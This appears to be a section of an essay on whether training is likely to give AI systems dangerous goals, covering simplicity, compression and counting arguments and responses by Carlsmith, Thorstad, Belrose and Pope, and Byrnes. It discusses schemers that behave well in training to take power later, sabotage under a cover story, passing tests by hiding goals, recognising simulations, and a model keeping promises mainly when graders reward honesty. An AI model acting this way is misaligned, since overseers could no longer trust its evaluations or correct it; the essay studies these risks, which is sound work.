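### Why the limits might remove good goals first

The limits might make a harmful goal more likely because human values are complicated. Bostrom remarked in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand or calculating pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He was presumably thinking of a programmer who has to write the goal down. A page of code can define the decimals of pi, but nobody has managed to define a good life. If developers can only install goals that they can define, the limits remove many good goals and leave most of the maximizing ones.

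Not all simple goals are dangerous. One harmless goal, "stay switched off", is shorter than most of Bostrom's examples. But few people would pay for an AI with that goal, so it does little to make a harmful goal less likely.

An agent that starts with good values might also simplify them. Bostrom points out that if part of a goal is very unlikely ever to affect a decision, storing or processing it can take more resources than it is worth. The agent then has a reason to delete that part.

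Suppose an agent has a rule that takes computing power to keep, and that it could instead use this power to achieve 1 extra unit a year of whatever it values. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rule will change a decision, in which case following it would be worth 500 units. The rule's expected benefit is half a unit a year, so the agent does better to delete it. If following the rule would be worth 5,000 units, the expected benefit would be 5 units a year, and the agent should keep it.

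This pressure to simplify mostly affects complicated goals. A paperclip maximizer's goal has almost nothing to cut, while human values include many provisions that seldom matter, such as what we owe to the dead or when a promise made under duress is binding.

However, the agent uses its present values to decide what to delete. If it cares about people, a rule against killing everyone is worth keeping even if the agent expects never to need it, because the stakes are enormous. The rule would also take up little of a large model's storage, and an agent could archive a rarely used rule instead of deleting it.

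The agents most likely to trim their values are therefore small ones with little memory, which are also the least dangerous. An agent that trims its values while it is small and grows later is more worrying. For example, a warehouse robot might reasonably conclude that it will never have to decide whether to demolish a city, and delete whatever it knew about that. After a series of upgrades, it might face that decision without the knowledge it deleted.

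### Christiano's conjecture

Paul Christiano conjectures that powerful AIs may be able to keep only some goals, perhaps only direct functions of what they sense. This would be a more serious problem if true, because human-friendly goals might not be among the goals they can keep.

This could matter when an AI replaces its planning system with a better one and needs to check that the new system serves the same goal. If the goal is a high number on one of its inputs, the AI can run the new system and read the number. If the goal is that people's lives go well, no input measures this directly. The AI has to rely on its own judgement, which may be slightly off, and the new system will judge the next replacement. If each replacement preserved 99% of the previous system's goal, about 37% of the original goal would be left after 100 replacements.

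The conjecture would exclude both the classic paperclip maximizer and the friendly AI, because neither a paperclip nor a good life is a sensation. Excluding dangerous goals can still raise the share of remaining goals that are dangerous, if a larger fraction of the safe ones is excluded too. Suppose that half of all goals are dangerous, and the conjecture removes 90% of the dangerous goals and 99% of the safe ones. The dangerous share then rises from 50% to 91%. The remaining goals would include maximizing a reward signal, which can give an agent reason to take control of whatever produces the signal. Yudkowsky calls the conjecture, if true, "bad news rather than good news".

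This remains a conjecture. An AI could get around the obstacle by asking people, or other AIs, how well people's lives are going, since it receives their answers as inputs. But an AI that checks its goal against those answers could gradually come to want favorable answers, and so indirectly become a reward-seeker.

### Does intelligence compress goals?

There is also a more speculative argument that becoming more intelligent pushes an agent towards a simple goal like making paperclips. It starts from the idea that intelligence is largely compression. A physicist who knows the law of gravity, for example, doesn't need to memorise the position of every planet on every date. If a mind gets smarter by finding shorter descriptions of everything it represents, including its goals, then its goals should get simpler too.

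The shortest goals plausibly have two features. First, the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the parts, so the agent can ignore how the parts interact. "More paperclips" works like this, but "a good party" doesn't, because a second band playing at the same time makes the party worse. Second, the goal has broad scope, because limits have to be defined. Changing "as many paperclips as possible anywhere" to "as many as possible in this room" adds a definition of a room, including whether doorways count. An agent whose goal has both features wants to fill all the space it can reach with copies of some small pattern.

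Training might not prevent this. An AI that started covering the office in small patterns would get a low score, but one that understood its situation could behave well in training so that it could pursue its goal later. Its behaviour in training would then hardly depend on its goal, so any pressure towards simplicity could keep simplifying the goal without lowering the score.

People sometimes do something similar. Hedonic utilitarians start with the ordinary mixture of human values, including honesty, dignity and friendship, and decide that these matter only because they produce pleasure. The most consistent of them would like to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Preference utilitarians, who want people to get what they want, keep more of the original mixture, so their theory is harder to state.

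The weak point in the argument is that a shorter description of a goal need not change the goal. Lossless compression makes a photograph's file smaller but leaves the picture the same. Similarly, an agent that finds a simpler way to represent human welfare can still want exactly what it wanted before. Compression changes the goal only if it discards something, and an agent that cares about what would be lost has a reason to prevent that. Defenders of the argument reply that a mind's beliefs can't be cleanly separated from its wants, so a habit of simplifying beliefs will also change its values, which does seem to happen in moral philosophers.

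Smarter minds usually have more complicated goals, though. A dog wants more things than a single-celled organism, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. A smarter mind may represent each thing more briefly, but it also represents many more things. The compression argument describes one possible pressure toward simpler goals, and we don't know whether it is stronger than the tendency for smarter minds to find more things to want.

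### Twenty bits for any concept

Bostrom's remark about simple goals is much less persuasive when an AI has learned from human writing. Such an AI already has the concept of fairness, so a goal can refer to fairness without defining it.

If the AI has about a million concepts, picking one takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Picking "fairness" takes about as many bits as picking "paperclip", even though fairness is far more complicated. So for this kind of AI, the storage limit doesn't obviously tend to remove good goals first.

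However, a safe goal may need more than one concept. An agent that wanted only to minimize unfairness could do so by leaving nobody alive to be treated unfairly. Suppose a safe goal has to combine ten concepts. If each concept takes 20 bits and a number for its importance takes another 10, the goal takes 300 bits, which is 280 more than "paperclip".

The safe goal's extra 280 bits would take up a negligible share of the storage in a model with a trillion parameters. But if we halve a goal's probability for each extra bit, the safe goal is about 10⁸⁴ times less likely than the paperclip goal. People who agree about the length of a goal can therefore disagree completely about the danger, depending on whether they use that length to measure storage or probability.

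*Scheming AIs* describes two ways in which training could favour simpler goals. First, a simpler goal might free up parameters that the model can use to earn more reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason for simplicity to matter, but the saving is tiny. Second, training might favour simplicity even when it doesn't increase reward. He mentions some evidence that neural networks lean towards simple functions, which may be part of why they work so well, since patterns in the real world tend to be simple. But he notes that this explanation doesn't carry over easily to goals, because a goal, unlike a theory of the planets, can't be true or false.

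A very strong preference for short goals would also have strange results. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" were the shortest long-term goal available to a model with a detailed knowledge of physics. A model trained only to collect gold coins should then end up with that goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical, and a goal related to gold or coins seems much more likely. If so, goals that training makes prominent have an advantage over goals that are merely short, and developers have some influence over which goals become prominent.

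Limits on computing time may even make dangerous goals less likely. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with "schemers", models that behave well in training to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its goal, then keep checking whether the time has come to stop. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to keep its cover story consistent. An honest model doesn't need to do any of this. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning probably uses more of a model's resources than a shorter goal could save. The difference may shrink as models improve and the extra reasoning becomes easier for them.

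### Understanding values and having them

An AI that has learned from human writing knows a lot about morality, and several critics think this makes dangerous goals much less likely. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

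Thorstad replies that this would be a natural mistake for a machine with only a hard-coded instruction. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, and said that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

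This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will take its instructions literally because it doesn't understand what people meant. But an agent can understand a value without holding it, as a con artist understands trust in order to exploit it. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say about right and wrong, but this knowledge gives it no reason to make fewer paperclips.

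We would also expect GPT-4o's reply from a model that cared about people, one that wanted approval, or one that had only learned how assistants talk, so we can't tell them apart by asking the question. The late version of o3 presumably understood promises equally well whichever set of documents it had read, but it kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Moral understanding still affects how likely a harmful goal is, because an AI can't adopt a value it has no way to represent. A language model could care about suffering, whereas no training could make a chess program do so. But the same understanding also makes dangerous goals possible, including some that a simpler machine could never have, such as wanting to be worshipped.

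Heylighen sees a closer connection between the two, since he thinks that language models absorb human values from the writing they imitate. His example in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model may complete with "evil" but almost certainly won't complete with "a type of motor sport". He also thinks that no AI could cope with the real world without such a filter. In terms of the formula, he is therefore claiming that limits on computing remove nearly all the dangerous goals and leave the human ones.

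His example works because the sentence sounds like the start of a moral statement. Human writing also includes thrillers, histories of conquest and the memoirs of dictators, and a model can continue those just as fluently. People's values aren't uniformly safe either, since quite a few people have wanted empires. So learning from human text probably does make human-like goals more common, but we can't assume they are all safe.

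Thorstad also argues that accidental goals become rarer as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations. A simple agent that learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys for their own sake and ignoring the chests, but he argues that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. Wide experience does rule out many accidental goals, but it has less effect on a goal that leads to good behaviour in every situation the developers thought to include.

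### Does selection narrow the field in our favour?

Some people are optimistic because training can't produce just any combination of goals and beliefs. An agent's goals and beliefs develop together, and both persist because they helped it do whatever the selection process rewarded. The agents we are likely to meet are therefore a small and perhaps predictable fraction of the possible ones.

This seems right, and it gives researchers something to study. But the few goals that remain can still be bad. Natural selection was also highly selective, yet it gave animals goals such as food and sex rather than the goal of spreading their genes, which is what it rewarded. An AI might similarly acquire whatever goals tended to earn reward, including pleasing graders.

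Developers also select which AIs to release. A company won't knowingly release an AI that announces a plan to seize power, and probably won't release one that keeps interrupting its work to campaign for its own rights. Suppose half of a company's candidate AIs have dangerous goals, and its tests catch 80% of those while wrongly rejecting 10% of the safe ones. Among the AIs that pass, the dangerous share falls from 50% to 18%. A second, independent round of tests with the same error rates would reduce it to about 5%.

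The second test may not be independent of the first. The AIs that passed the first test include those that are best at hiding their goals, and that same skill may get them through the second. Testing would then mostly remove the dangerous AIs that are easy to catch.

### From possible to likely

The name "orthogonality thesis" has probably made it easier for people to go from "a hostile superintelligence is possible" to "a hostile one is nearly certain". In statistics, "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, so the name suggests that knowing an AI's intelligence doesn't help predict its goals.

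Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't imply this, and he assumes in his remark about simple goals that some goals are easier to build than others. Even if an intelligent agent could have unsafe goals in principle, there are many ways for its goals to be safe in practice. Developers strongly prefer AIs that don't kill them. The easiest route to advanced AI might be to copy human brains, or to build many narrow services instead of one general agent. All of this is compatible with the thesis, though none of it is guaranteed.

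### The dispute over counting

Many arguments that AI will probably be dangerous still rely on some form of counting. Carlsmith sets out one about schemers, models that behave well in training to advance some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal could lead a model to do this, whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, while a model that honestly does what its training rewards needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, training should produce a schemer, other things being equal, because more goals lead to scheming.

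Carlsmith doesn't accept this "strict" version, because training may favour some kinds of model over others. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, though he admits it is unprincipled. On this version, there are so many ways to end up with a schemer that we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason not to.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that use two numbers below 10,000. Networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen. But a network could get all 992 right and give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, and nearly all the ways of doing this are very bad at addition. By the logic of counting, the network should have only memorised the 992 answers.

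Other researchers deliberately produced networks that did almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on anything new. These networks were often close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possibilities gives no evidence about what training will produce, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

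Their parody defeats the crude form of the argument, but several readers replied that it counts patterns of answers when it should count the networks that produce them. Suppose a network has room for 100 bits. If a rule for addition takes 30 bits, the other 70 can be anything, so 2⁷⁰ different networks can add. If memorising the training answers takes 80 bits, only 20 are free, so 2²⁰ networks memorise. Far more networks add than memorise, even though there are more wrong patterns of answers than right ones. Counting networks therefore correctly predicts that they learn to add.

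In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that if a design works with any long-term goal, because the agent will give the right answers in training anyway, then the bits that specify the goal can take any value. They are like the 70 spare bits in the adding network. If the goal takes 20 bits to specify, there are about a million versions of that design for every one with a particular good goal. The counting and simplicity arguments are therefore the same argument, and it still favours schemers.

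In this toy version, the schemers' advantage is only 20 bits, so they lose it if scheming requires more than 20 extra bits of machinery for planning and concealment. Byrnes accepts that deception is more complicated than honesty, but his argument is about very powerful AIs, which would need the ability to plan and deceive for other reasons. He agrees that counting provides negligible evidence about systems for which scheming isn't a realistic option.

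Another reader asked what counting adds once we weight the possibilities properly. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but anyone can make a good guess. Counting works for lottery tickets only because each has the same chance. Defenders answered that they have tried every reasonable weighting they can think of, and goals that people would be happy with are rare under all of them. In a similar exchange in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the post's author objects that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments".

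Both sides could be right about the starting point and still disagree about where training ends up, because training is very selective. Carlsmith imagines there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one. If each step of training can halve the range of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio. He thinks training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

A training step can only separate goals that lead to different behaviour. One agent was trained to collect a coin that was always on the right, and it learned to run to the right instead. According to a reader of Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. No one had to rule out the astronomical number of other strange goals one at a time. If the coin had stayed on the right, another million training steps would not have separated the goal of getting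 the coin from the goal of running to the right.

The goals that matter most are difficult to test for. An AI that cares about people and one that is waiting to take control would differ most clearly when they could take control and nobody could stop them. Developers can't safely create that situation. They can simulate it, but a capable AI may recognise the simulation.

The post on counting suggests a comparison with evolution. Of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most might produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet nearly all the animals that are actually that intelligent have limbs, because evolution worked on creatures that had to move around. According to the post, we don't know how hard it would be to set up a selection process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution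 produced legs, which it could at least test by letting animals walk.
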